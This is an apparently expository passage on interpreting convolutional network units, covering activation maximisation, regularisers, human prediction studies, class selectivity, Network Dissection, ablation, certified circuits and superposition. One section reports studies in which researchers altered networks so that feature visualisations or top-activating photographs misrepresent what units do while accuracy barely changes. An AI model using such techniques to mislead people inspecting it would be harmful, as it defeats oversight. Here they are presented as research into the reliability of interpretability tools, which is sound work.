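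The method did clarify some cases that top patches had left unclear. One fifth-layer channel had top patches with little in common, but the projections showed that it responded to grass in the background. Second-layer projections showed corners and combinations of edges and colours, and third-layer ones showed textures such as mesh. Dog faces and birds' legs appeared in the fourth layer and whole objects in the fifth. The small AlexNet has no counterpart to those later convolutional layers, and its second-layer channels take input from a much larger share of the image, so we can't assume the same sequence applies to it.

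Zeiler and Fergus also checked the projections by moving a grey square across a photograph and recording the total activation of the channel with the strongest response. The activation fell sharply when the square covered the structure in the projection, which is good evidence that the structure excited the channel.

The same experiment showed that a channel can respond strongly to something that does not determine the classification. In a photograph of a car, the strongest fifth-layer channel responded to lettering on the car, but the probability of the correct class depended most on the wheel. In another photograph, the strongest channel responded to people's faces, while the classification depended on the dog.

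### Computing an image that excites a unit

Activation maximisation doesn't need a photograph. If a(x) is the unit's activation for an image x, the method searches for

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\,[\,a(x)-\lambda R(x)\,]$$

where R(x) is a penalty on unnatural images and λ sets its strength. The search usually starts from random noise. The network computes the activation, and backpropagation gives its gradient, which states how the activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The algorithm then changes all the pixels in the direction that raises the objective,

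$$x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x}[\,a(x)-\lambda R(x)\,]$$

with a small step size η, and repeats this many times while the weights stay fixed. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that the problem generally isn't convex, so the search may stop at a local maximum, and different starting images can lead to different results.

The resulting image depends on which a(x) we maximise. If we maximise one position in a second-layer map, only a patch 15 pixels wide changes. Maximising the average of the map tends to fill the whole image with repetitions of a pattern. For a unit after a ReLU, we should maximise its value before the ReLU, because the gradient is zero if the starting image leaves the unit's output at zero.

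The search also needs a limit on contrast. Apart from the effects of biases and normalisation, doubling an image's pixel values doubles a convolutional response, so an unrestricted search could keep increasing the response forever. In the small AlexNet, we could include preprocessing in the search, since it gives every image the same overall contrast. But the search could still flatten everything outside the 15-pixel patch, which would let the contrast inside the patch rise to almost twice the normal level.

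### What the regularisers do to the picture

Without further restrictions, the search often produces fine, high-contrast speckle that is hard to interpret. Researchers therefore add regularisers. Some are penalties in R(x), and others change the search itself. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) describes most of the common ones.

| Regulariser | Effect on the picture | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
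| Penalty on the size of pixel values | lower contrast; pixels with no influence stay grey | weakens faint but real patterns |
| Penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels (total variation) | smoother areas, fewer speckles | suppresses fine texture |
| Blurring between steps | removes patterns a few pixels across | suppresses fine texture and softens edges |
| Random shifts, rotations and changes of scale before each step | keeps patterns that excite the unit despite these changes | hides dependence on exact position |
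| Searching over waves of different widths instead of pixels (Fourier method) | more large-scale structure | the search ends at a different local maximum |
| Fixing the strength of each wave at that of a typical image, and searching only over its position (MACO) | a natural balance of coarse and fine detail | excludes patterns with an unusual balance |
| A generative network trained on real images | realistic objects | detail may come from the generator |

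Each row describes a choice about what the picture may contain. A generator has the most serious drawback, because its picture could show a convincing frog even if the unit had responded only to green. Görgün and colleagues' own method, VITAL, instead adjusts the image until the activations in selected layers have a similar distribution to those for real reference images. The reference images are photographs of the class for a class unit, and the patches that activate the unit most for an intermediate one. This makes the pictures more natural, but it also means that some of their content comes from the photographs the researcher supplied.

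Regularisation can even prevent the search from finding an image that strongly excites the unit. Görgün and colleagues examined 90 intermediate units of a ResNet50 (a deeper, more recent kind of convolutional network) trained on ImageNet. On average, pictures from the Fourier method and MACO excited the units less than each unit's 50 top-ranked photographs did. Other researchers have found that synthetic images usually produce much larger activations than photographs, so the result seems to depend on the network and the settings. Printing the activation beside each picture would at least let readers see when the search has failed.

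### What changes at 32 pixels

Settings suited to ImageNet can erase the patterns that a CIFAR-10 network detects. Blurring with a standard deviation of σ pixels multiplies the contrast of stripes with a cycle of P pixels by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/P^2}$$

A Gaussian blur with σ = 1 pixel preserves 85% of the contrast of stripes that repeat every 11 pixels, the width of a first-layer filter in the original AlexNet. It preserves 29% for stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, which fit in the small AlexNet's 5-pixel filters, and less than 1% for stripes that repeat every 2 pixels. If the blur is applied after every step, the loss accumulates.

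Speckle is harder to judge in a CIFAR-10 network than in one that takes larger images. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a pattern that repeats every two or three pixels looks like noise, and removing it leaves plenty to see. In the small AlexNet's 28-pixel crop, such a pattern may be what a first-layer filter detects. It may also be an artefact of max-pooling, which sends the gradient back to only one position in each window and so makes the updates to the image patchy. Adding the speckle to ordinary photographs, and comparing its effect on the unit's response with that of random noise of equal contrast, would help to distinguish these explanations.

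The available CIFAR-10 results suggest that the pictures are often unrecognisable. Görgün and colleagues visualised the class units of a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10. The network assigned only 6% of the Fourier pictures to the class whose unit they were meant to excite. This can happen because an image that raises the frog score may raise the truck score even more. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with descriptions, recognised 11% of the pictures, about the rate expected from random guessing among ten classes. The network assigned 100% of VITAL's pictures to the intended class, and CLIP recognised 78% of them, compared with 85% of real CIFAR-10 photographs. Because VITAL uses real images of the class as its reference, these high scores don't show that a class unit alone contains enough information to produce a recognisable object.

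### Several kinds of preferred image

Showing one image per unit also hides the variety of inputs that the unit responds to. An output unit for "horse" may respond strongly to both a horse's head seen from the front and a whole horse seen from the side. The search follows the gradient to one local maximum, so the resulting image may show only the head, or blend the two views into something that resembles neither.

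Multifaceted visualisation first sorts a unit's top images into groups of similar images, then produces a picture for each group. Görgün and colleagues did something similar with three ImageNet classes. They divided the training photographs of each class into ten clusters and used the 50 photographs nearest each cluster's centre as references for a picture. In the ResNet50's last hidden layer, the pictures were spread across the clusters, which suggests that a class has several typical appearances for that network. However, the clusters influenced the pictures directly, and the method would produce ten pictures even for a channel that tracked only greenness, so the experiment can't show how many kinds of image the unit itself distinguishes.

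One could group the top patches of a channel in a small AlexNet the same way. If the groups have something in common, such as several views of wheels, one description may cover them all. Some units respond to unrelated things and need more than one description.

### Do the pictures help people predict a unit's response?

Borowski and colleagues tested this with channels in Inception V1, a network trained on ImageNet. They showed people synthetic or natural reference images for a channel, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more strongly. One photograph came from the top of the channel's ranking and the other from the bottom. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

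In the main experiment, ten people chose correctly 92% of the time with natural reference images and 82% with synthetic ones. Without any reference images, they were close to chance. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with natural images. In another experiment with 23 people, participants shown only one reference image chose correctly 73% of the time when it was natural and 65% when it was synthetic. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels chosen for their clear pictures gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen ones.

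The synthetic pictures were clearly informative, but ordinary photographs were more so. Part of that advantage may come from the task, which measures how well people can match images, because natural test images are easier to match with natural references. Someone who has seen nine photographs of dogs can pick a tenth dog without knowing whether the channel tracks fur, snouts or grass. The two options were also as different as possible, so the scores are close to an upper limit.

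*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) uses a harder task that comes closer to testing what causes a response. Participants see the same photograph twice, with a different region covered each time, and choose the version that still strongly activates the unit. In the green example, they would have to decide whether covering the frog or the grass reduces the response more.

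*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) adapts this task to test MACO. Participants were randomly assigned to see MACO pictures, pictures from an older method or no pictures. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports results from 174 participants who judged output units in three ImageNet networks. The kind of visualisation they saw and the network they judged both had a significant effect on their chance of choosing correctly.

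Görgün and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 42 people and an ImageNet ResNet50:

| Method | Correct, class units | Correct, intermediate units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95% |
| MACO | 93% | 89% |
| Fourier method | 90% | 87% |

This study covered only four class units and nine intermediate ones, and it compared synthetic pictures only with one another. Newer methods are probably more helpful, but their scores don't show that they beat natural images, because the participants, networks and test images differ from those of Borowski and colleagues. None of these studies used a network trained on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 images are so small that people might struggle to recognise even the natural references.

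### When the picture and the behaviour come apart

A picture made by activation maximisation can be clear and still misrepresent how a unit responds to photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Don't trust your eyes* by deliberately altering networks. They added a small circuit to Inception V1 that distinguished photographs from synthetic images. Each class unit received its usual signal for photographs but another class's signal during activation maximisation, so its picture showed the wrong object. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they made the pictures for all 512 channels of one layer nearly identical with no loss of accuracy.

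Someone inspecting the architecture might notice such additions. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) obtained similar results by changing only the weights, and some of their experiments used CIFAR-10. They trained 16 VGG networks, combining four depths with four widths, and altered each one so that activation maximisation for its "cat" unit produced a goldfish. VGG networks have many more layers than the small AlexNet.

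In the widest networks, the picture closely matched the goldfish, and test accuracy fell by only 2 to 5 percentage points. Hiding the picture in the narrowest networks lowered accuracy by 30 to 51 points. We can't confidently place the small AlexNet on this scale because it is much shallower than all of these networks. The experiments also covered only output units, and the search used no regularisers.

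Top photographs can also be manipulated. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) altered an AlexNet trained on ImageNet so that different photographs replaced almost all the top ones they displayed for channels in its fifth convolutional layer. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. In another version, photographs of goldfish became the top photographs for many channels.

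Much of the channels' behaviour survived these changes. Nanfack and colleagues compared how each channel ranked a large set of images before and after the manipulation, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average correlation was 0.53 when they removed the original top photographs and 0.65 when they promoted the goldfish. So a channel's few top photographs can change completely while the rest of its ranking changes much less. The early layers were harder to manipulate, and their top photographs changed less in content. This is mildly reassuring for the small AlexNet's two convolutional layers, although the early layers that Nanfack and colleagues tested belong to a deeper network.

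Attacks that changed either a unit's top photographs or its synthetic picture left the other largely intact. When Nanfack and colleagues replaced a channel's top photographs, the synthetic picture stayed largely the same. When Bareeva and colleagues changed the synthetic picture for a "wolf spider" unit in an ImageNet ResNet-50, about 72 of its top 100 photographs remained. Comparing the photographs with the synthetic picture would therefore have exposed either manipulation, but neither team tried to change both at once.

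### Networks that nobody has altered

Most people who study a CIFAR-10 AlexNet have trained it themselves and needn't worry about sabotage, so the experiment Geirhos and colleagues ran on an ordinary Inception V1 is more relevant to them. If a synthetic image for the "cat" unit shows the features the network uses to identify cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. To test this, they computed the rank correlation between a layer's activations for two images, then rescaled the results so that 1 was the average similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 was the average between photographs of different classes.

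In the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity score for synthetic images was close to 0, meaning that photographs of cats, for example, were about as similar to a synthetic cat image as to photographs of pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the pictures don't explain how the network processes natural images. That seems too strong for the earliest layers, where a synthetic image may differ simply because its colours and fine detail are unusual, and they accept that such differences would be harmless. The low similarity in the middle layers is stronger evidence, because units there respond to textures and parts of objects. But the correlation includes every unit in a layer, even those irrelevant to cats, so a picture containing only a cat's ear might score poorly and still show a feature the network uses. The same test would be easy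 to run on the small AlexNet, which has ten class units and only four layers before the output.

They also proved a theorem about what the best image can reveal in principle. Suppose that for a unit f we know the images with the highest and lowest activations, and both of those activations. From this we try to predict its activation for any other image. Always guessing the midpoint gives an error of at most half the unit's range. The theorem states that no method of prediction can guarantee anything better. For any unit f and any method, there is another unit f′ with the same two images and the same extreme activations for which the prediction g has an error of at least

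$$\max_x |f'(x)-g(x)|\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,(f_{\max}-f_{\min})$$

This holds for neural networks in general, including trained ones. A related theorem is that we can't even guarantee that we can predict whether an activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

The image a channel responds to most strongly may not distinguish it from other channels. For example, two channels may both respond most strongly to the same green patch, but when only half the patch is green, one may respond half as strongly and the other not at all.

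Guarantees of this kind concern the worst case. The image with the large error may be one that no camera would produce, and f′ may be unlike any unit that training tends to create. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict Borowski and colleagues' finding that participants predicted responses to photographs well above chance.

The result also depends on which images the search may consider, even for a linear function of several pixels, such as a first-layer filter. If we fix the norm of the patch, the best patch is a picture of the filter, which shows the signs and relative sizes of the weights. Geirhos and colleagues instead let every pixel vary independently between 0 and 1. The best image then has a 1 wherever the weight is positive and a 0 wherever it is negative, so it shows only the signs. Deeper units have no such simple solution under either restriction.

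### Using the pictures as hypotheses

Defenders of the method reply that a visualisation is meant to suggest a hypothesis, which researchers should then check on natural images. Geirhos and colleagues accept this use and recommend visualisations for exploration rather than confirmation, always together with examples from the dataset. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* adds that optimisation can separate what causes a response from what only occurs alongside it. The photographs that activate a unit most can't do this, because a photograph with a green patch may also contain grass and a frog, and any of the three could be causing the response.

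This argument is somewhat persuasive for the green channel in the small AlexNet. If the search produced plain green with no blades of grass, the colour explanation would be more likely. But a smoothing penalty would also remove the blades, even if the channel responded to them. We could repeat the search without smoothing to see whether they appeared. If they did, we could use the altered patches and the photographs of brown frogs and green trucks to test whether the channel's response to ordinary images depends on the blades.

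## Do single units stand for classes or parts of objects, and does the network need them?

If a channel's top patches all show frogs, we might call it a frog detector. That label implies that the channel responds much more strongly to frogs than to anything else, which we can check by averaging its activations over each class. It also implies that the network needs the channel to recognise frogs, which we can check only by switching the channel off. The evidence below comes from other convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and from AlexNets trained on larger photographs.

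### Scoring a preference for one class

Class selectivity is a score for how much a unit's average activation differs between classes. Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, compute it for a CIFAR-10 network with three convolutional layers and 224 filters. They average a channel's activation over its whole map and then over all the images of a class. Dividing the ten class averages by their sum gives a distribution p, and the score is

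$$1-\frac{H(p)}{\log 10},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_{c=1}^{10}p_c\log p_c$$

The score is 0 when all ten averages are equal, because the entropy H(p) is then at its maximum, log 10. It is 1 when the channel responds to only one class.

Intermediate scores are harder to interpret because channels that respond to different sets of classes can have similar scores. A channel that responds equally to the six animal classes and never to a vehicle has H(p) = log 6 and scores 0.22. A channel with 55% of its total on frogs and 5% on each of the other classes scores 0.27.

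Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, use a different index, which compares the highest class average with the mean of the other nine:

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

This index distinguishes the two channels easily, but it has a blind spot of its own.

| Average activation by class | Entropy score | Index of Morcos and colleagues |
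|---|---|---|
| Equal for six animals, zero for vehicles | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 55% of the total on frogs, 5% on each other class | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| 1 for cats, 0.9 for dogs, zero for the rest | 0.70 | 0.82 |

The index does not distinguish the channel for cats and dogs from the one for frogs. Printing all ten averages avoids both problems and takes little space.

Even the ten class averages don't show how responses vary within a class. A channel that responds weakly to every frog can have the same average as one that responds ten times as strongly to a tenth of them. Both scores also depend on a unit's baseline. Suppose a unit in the small AlexNet's first fully connected layer averages 1.1 for frogs and 0.1 for every other class, which gives an entropy score of 0.27. Adding 1 to its activation for every image lowers the score to 0.01, but the next layer's biases can cancel the added constant exactly,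 so the network's outputs needn't change.

The scores that Chouman and colleagues store also may not follow their formula. One first-layer filter in their examples has a stored selectivity of 0.16 and an overall average of 0.128, with class averages of 0.154 for automobiles, 0.142 for frogs and 0.138 for trucks. With averages this even, the formula can't give a score above about 0.03.

Morcos and colleagues found that selectivity increased with depth in an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Many channels were highly selective in networks trained without batch normalisation, but far fewer were in networks trained with it. The small AlexNet has no batch normalisation, so it may well have more selective channels than a MiniAlexNet that does.

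### Matching channels to labelled concepts

A class score can't identify a unit as a wheel detector, because automobiles and trucks both have wheels and CIFAR-10 has no wheel label. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes Network Dissection, a method that uses images with much more detailed labels. Its image collection, Broden, has about 1,200 labels for objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. Most apply to particular pixels, so the outline of each wheel or leg is known.

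For each channel, the method works as follows:

1. Run all the Broden images through the network and find the activation that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. Enlarge each response map to the size of its image and mark the region above that level.
3. Compare the marked regions M with the labelled regions L for each concept, adding up areas over all the images:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\sum|M\cap L|}{\sum|M\cup L|}$$

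4. If the result is above 0.04 for at least one concept, call the channel a detector and label it with the highest-scoring concept.

The threshold of 0.04 is lenient for small concepts. If a concept covers 1% of all pixels, a channel reaches the threshold when about 12% of its marked region falls on the concept. That is twelve times what we would expect by chance, but 88% of the channel's strongest responses could still be to something else. For large concepts, the threshold can be impossible to reach. The marked region covers roughly 0.5% of the pixels, so even when all of it lies on the concept, the score is at most 0.5% divided by the concept's share of the pixels. A concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels therefore cannot reach 0.04.

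Zhou and colleagues applied the method to an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and to one with the same architecture trained to recognise types of places. They also asked people to describe each unit from its top patches, and had other people check the descriptions. The table gives the number of units with a description that people accepted. The original table isn't labelled to show which of the two networks it covers.

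| Convolutional layer | Interpretable units | Colour | Texture | Part | Object | Scene or material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Second | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 0 | 22 | 6 |
| Third | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 13 | 109 | 17 |
| Fourth | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 17 | 127 | 23 |
| Fifth | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 16 | 114 | 29 |

Colours and textures dominate the first two layers, and objects dominate the last three. Few units match parts of objects, with at most 17 in any layer. Some of the units labelled as objects may actually respond to a part or a texture. A unit that tracks fur responds most strongly inside the outlines of dogs, and if the collection has no label for fur, "dog" may be the best match.

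Human raters found the automatic labels most convincing in the fifth layer and less convincing for textures and in the early layers. The method labelled one fourth-layer unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines". The weaker labels in early layers matter for the small AlexNet because both its convolutional layers are early ones.

### Concept images for a 32-pixel network

Broden is a poor match for a network trained on CIFAR-10 because its photographs often show whole rooms or streets, while a CIFAR-10 image has one dominant object. Shrinking a photograph from 224 pixels wide to the 28 that the small AlexNet takes reduces a 30-pixel-wide wheel to less than 4 pixels, so a channel that detects the larger wheels in CIFAR-10 may not respond to it.

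We could instead run only the convolutional layers on the full-size photograph, since their filters work on an image of any size. But then the wheel would be twice as wide as a second-layer channel's 15-pixel receptive field, which would cover only a piece of the rim. Either way, if we found no match, the network could lack a wheel detector or the wheels could have been the wrong size.

The vocabulary is also unsuitable because 468 of its labels are for scenes, and distinguishing a kitchen from a bedroom is of little use in sorting animals and vehicles. Zhou and colleagues point out that a unit scores badly if the concept it matches is missing from the collection, so a low count of detectors may be due to the labels as much as to the network.

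Colour is the easiest category to adapt to CIFAR-10. An algorithm assigns one of eleven colour names to every pixel in Broden, and we could run it on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The threshold would need changing, because each colour covers about 9% of the pixels on average, and the most common ones would probably exceed the 12.5% limit. Textures could also work if we cut small patches from texture photographs instead of shrinking them. For parts of objects, someone would have to outline wheels, wings and legs in CIFAR-10 images.

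### Switching channels off

These scores describe when a channel responds. To find out whether the network needs it, Morcos and colleagues ablated channels. They set a channel's whole map to zero for every image, left the rest of the network unchanged and measured how much worse the network's answers became.

Replacing a channel's output with its average did more damage in their CIFAR-10 networks than replacing it with zero, probably because ReLU channels often output zero. If a channel outputs 10 for a tenth of images and 0 for the rest, its average is 1, a value it never takes, whereas zero is correct for nine images out of ten. In the small AlexNet, zeroing a channel before response normalisation has a minor side effect, because the channel no longer contributes to its neighbours' divisors. Zeroing it after normalisation avoids this.

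The 11-layer network uses 3 by 3 filters and has 64 to 512 channels per layer. Morcos and colleagues progressively removed channels from its last three layers, in ten different random orders, and plotted training accuracy against the share removed. Accuracy always fell from near 100% to chance, but it fell substantially faster in networks trained on partly or fully shuffled labels than in those trained on true labels. More shuffling didn't always mean a steeper fall. Adding random noise to all the channels produced the same difference between the two groups.

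These curves, together with the results of Staats and colleagues on deleting singular values, suggest that a network trained on true labels stores what it has learned with a good deal of redundancy, so removing a random channel has little effect on its performance.

The same pattern appeared among 200 networks that were trained on unshuffled CIFAR-10 labels and differed only in starting weights, image order and learning rate. The five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. Across 192 networks with varied training settings, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. Networks with batch normalisation were much more robust than those without it, so the small AlexNet may be more fragile than most of these networks.

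### Selective channels are no more important

Morcos and colleagues then removed channels one at a time and compared the increase in test error with each channel's selectivity. In the CIFAR-10 network, the rank correlation was −0.428, so removing a more selective channel tended to increase the error less.

Part of this negative correlation may come from differences between layers. Selectivity increases with depth, while the damage from removing a single channel decreases, perhaps because the first layer has 64 channels and the last has 512. Pooling all the layers would therefore give a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. Within individual layers, the researchers found a negative relationship in the early layers and none in the later ones, so there is no layer in which more selective channels mattered more.

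The comparison gave similar results when repeated with mutual information, which also gives credit to channels that carry information about several classes. In the same network, selective channels also tended to have smaller weights.

Morcos and colleagues conclude that studying highly selective units, or computing the images that most excite single units, may be a misleading way to understand a network. I think this is a sound warning against explaining a network by its most striking channels. The experiment showed only that selective channels matter no more than others, not that they do nothing. Morcos and colleagues also note that they tested selectivity only for classes, so a channel that tracks a property such as greenness could still be important.

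### Harm to a single class

Average accuracy over all the test images can hide the damage from losing a frog detector. In a network that classifies 80% of each of the ten classes correctly, removing one channel might lower accuracy on frogs to 40% and leave the other classes unchanged. Overall accuracy would then fall by 4 points, to 76%. Removing another channel might lower accuracy by 5 points in every class, which would bring overall accuracy down to 75%. The second channel would seem more important by this measure, although removing the first halved accuracy on frogs. Removing one channel at a time can also miss a feature that two channels share, because either one may be enough on its own.

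For each class, Chouman and colleagues selected the filters that responded to it more than to any other class, and switched off the eight most selective of them together. They then tested the network on 100 images of that class that it had originally classified correctly. Accuracy fell by 38.3 points, from 100% to 61.7%. Switching off eight random filters lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

The gap between removing chosen filters and removing random ones grew with the number removed, from 11.2 points with three filters to 25.3 with five and 34.7 with eight. Each class therefore seems to depend on a group of filters. The deer class was an exception, with a gap of only 4.7 points. It also had the fewest selective filters, 24 compared with 29 to 57 for the other classes.

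These results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues. If switching off the frog filters reduced accuracy only on frog images, the 38.3-point drop in that one class out of ten would lower overall accuracy by about 3.8 points. Switching off eight random filters would lower it by about 3.6 points. On a measure that averages over classes, the frog filters would therefore look about as important as random ones.

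I am less sure that the damage is specific to the class. There were as many random filters as chosen ones, but the chosen ones might lie mostly in the last layer or have larger activations, and either could make removing them hurt every class more. It would help to pick random filters from the same layers with similar average activations, and to measure how switching off the frog filters affects the classification of trucks. Both checks would be quick to run on the small AlexNet.

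The researchers also amplified filters instead of ablating them. In images of one class, they multiplied the activations of eight filters for a different target class by 30, 50 or 70. The prediction switched to the target class in 76.3% of trials, compared with 6.7% when they amplified random filters. This shows that the filters can push the network towards a class. However, real photographs are very unlikely to produce activations that large, so the ablation result is better evidence of how the network classifies ordinary images.

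### Training against selectivity

Ablation removes selective units from a network that has already learned to use them. To test whether a network needs to develop such units, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a term to the training objective that either penalised or rewarded class selectivity. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, they reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without any loss of test accuracy, and almost to zero with a loss of about 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

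A network can classify well with almost no selective units because small differences add up. Suppose 96 of the 192 units in the small AlexNet's second hidden layer average 1.02 for frogs and 1.00 for every other class. Each then has a selectivity of about 0.01 by the index of Morcos and colleagues. If all 96 have a weight of 1 on the frog score, together they make the average frog score 1.92 higher for frogs than for other images. The frog score is a weighted sum of the units plus a constant, so if the units' averages were the same for every class, the average frog score would be the same for frogs and trucks. Any network like this that classifies well must therefore have some selectivity in its last hidden layer.

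These experiments show that a network can do without selective units if training discourages them. An ordinary network may still depend on the ones it has, since the penalty used in training may have led to a different solution.

By contrast, the training method in *NM-Hebb* (Miličević and Grbić, 2025) raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2 to 10 percentage points in five types of convolutional network, and the paper describes the resulting features as more selective. This seems to suggest that selectivity helps, but the method changes several things at once. One term in its objective ties each channel's average activation to its average weight, and another pulls images of the same class together in the last hidden layer. The higher selectivity may be a by-product of these changes rather than the cause of the gain in accuracy.

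### Circuits

If a class depends on groups of channels, we can look for the smallest group that is enough on its own, which researchers call a circuit. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched for circuits in a small ResNet with 72 filters in five convolutional layers, trained on CIFAR-10.

Their basic procedure starts with the whole network and three correctly classified test images of one class. It sets the filters to zero one at a time, from the last layer to the first. If the score for the correct class stays within 2.0 of its original value on all three images, the filter stays off; otherwise the procedure restores it. The filters that remain form the circuit. Over 100 sets of images, the circuits had 16.5 filters on average, or 23% of the network's filters. The two fully connected layers stayed intact throughout, so the same procedure would leave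 most of the small AlexNet's parameters unexamined.

The size of a circuit depends heavily on the tolerance. When the score had to stay within 0.1 instead of 2.0, again with zero as the replacement value, the average circuit grew to 65 filters, or 90% of the network. Most filters therefore have some effect on the score, and a circuit of 16 includes only those with effects too large for the chosen tolerance.

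A circuit found this way may work for the three images but fail for others almost identical to them. The researchers therefore developed a version of the method with a mathematical guarantee. They join the full network and the candidate circuit into one larger network that feeds the same image to both, then use a verification program to calculate bounds on the difference between their outputs. The bounds hold for every image in which each colour value lies within 0.015 of its value in one of the originals, an almost invisible change. A filter stays off only if the program can prove that the difference never exceeds 2.0.

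The certified circuits had 19.2 filters on average, only about three more than the uncertified ones. When the researchers checked the uncertified circuits in the same way, only 46.5% stayed within the tolerance for all such images. But finding a certified circuit took about 50 minutes, compared with a quarter of a second without certification.

### What the guarantee covers

Each proof covers only three images and others very close to them. A circuit certified for three frog images may fail on a fourth, and the circuits varied widely in size, with a standard deviation of about 10 filters, so we can't treat these circuits as the network's general method for recognising frogs.

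The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the circuit makes the same prediction as the network, because it limits the change in the correct class's score but not in the other nine. Suppose the full network gives an image of a frog a score of 6 for "frog" and 3 for "truck". A circuit that gives it 5 and 7 satisfies the condition but classifies the frog as a truck. Hadad and colleagues also tested a condition that compares the winning class with the runner-up, but on a network for handwritten digits.

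The circuits may not be the smallest possible either, because the procedure tests filters one at a time. If two filters have effects that cancel out, removing either one changes the score, so the procedure keeps both, even though the network would work just as well without the pair.

To guarantee that a circuit is as small as possible, Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, groups of units whose joint removal breaks the circuit's agreement with the network. Any working circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set. If adding units to a working circuit never makes it fail, the smallest group containing a member of every blocking set is also the smallest working circuit. But adding a unit can cause failure when the replacement value is zero, as the cancelling pair shows, so the researchers use a stricter test. The circuit must keep working when the units outside it take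 any values they could have across a range of similar images. They tried this search only on the network for handwritten digits, which has 31 units. The small AlexNet has 128 convolutional channels, and just checking every group of three would take more than 340,000 runs of the verification program.

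## Are the features directions spread over many units?

Some units, called polysemantic, have no sensible label because they respond strongly to several unrelated things. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes a channel in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet that responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. The channel's activation alone doesn't reveal which of the two is present. But if a second channel responds only to clocks, subtracting some of its activation from the first channel's leaves a quantity that tracks cauliflowers. The cauliflower feature is then a direction across the two channels.

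### Why a unit responds to unrelated things

One explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units. A layer with 64 channels has room for only 64 mutually perpendicular directions. If it stores 100 features, some of their directions must overlap, so a strong response to one feature also changes the readings for others. This effect is called interference.

A polysemantic unit can also occur in a layer with plenty of room. Let g be the greenness of a patch and e the strength of its horizontal edges, and suppose two units output

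$$u_1=\frac{g+e}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{g-e}{\sqrt2}$$

Both units respond to both properties, but (u₁ + u₂)/√2 equals g and (u₁ − u₂)/√2 equals e. The features are only rotated away from the unit axes and do not interfere with each other.

Redundancy is a third possibility. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, can lead a network to spread each feature over several units so that the feature survives the loss of any one. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, distinguish this from superposition because the copies take up space that other features could use. They add that regularisation can put two features in one unit by accident.

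If the features are only rotated relative to the units, the right choice of axes separates them perfectly, but no choice of axes can do this if they are in superposition.

### Three features in two units

The standard demonstration of superposition comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Their toy model squeezes a list of feature strengths f through a smaller number of units x and then tries to reconstruct it:

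$$x=Wf,\qquad f'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}x+b)$$

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. When features are rarely active, the model learns to represent more of them in x than there are units.

Suppose two units represent three features. The three feature directions can be 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. To read a feature, we take the dot product of the activations with its direction and apply a ReLU, with no bias.

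| True strengths | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0 | 0.45, 0.15, −0.6 | 0.45, 0.15, 0 |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.3, 0, −0.3 | 0.3, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the interference is negative and the ReLU removes all of it. When two are active, both readings shrink. The last row is an example from *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) in which two of the three features vanish.

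Interference is therefore harmless as long as the features seldom occur together. If each is active independently in 1% of patches, only about 1% of the patches with any active feature have more than one, compared with 33% if each is active in 30% of patches. In CIFAR-10 photographs, wheels are rare enough to share units with other features, but edges and strong colours are probably too common to share units without much interference.

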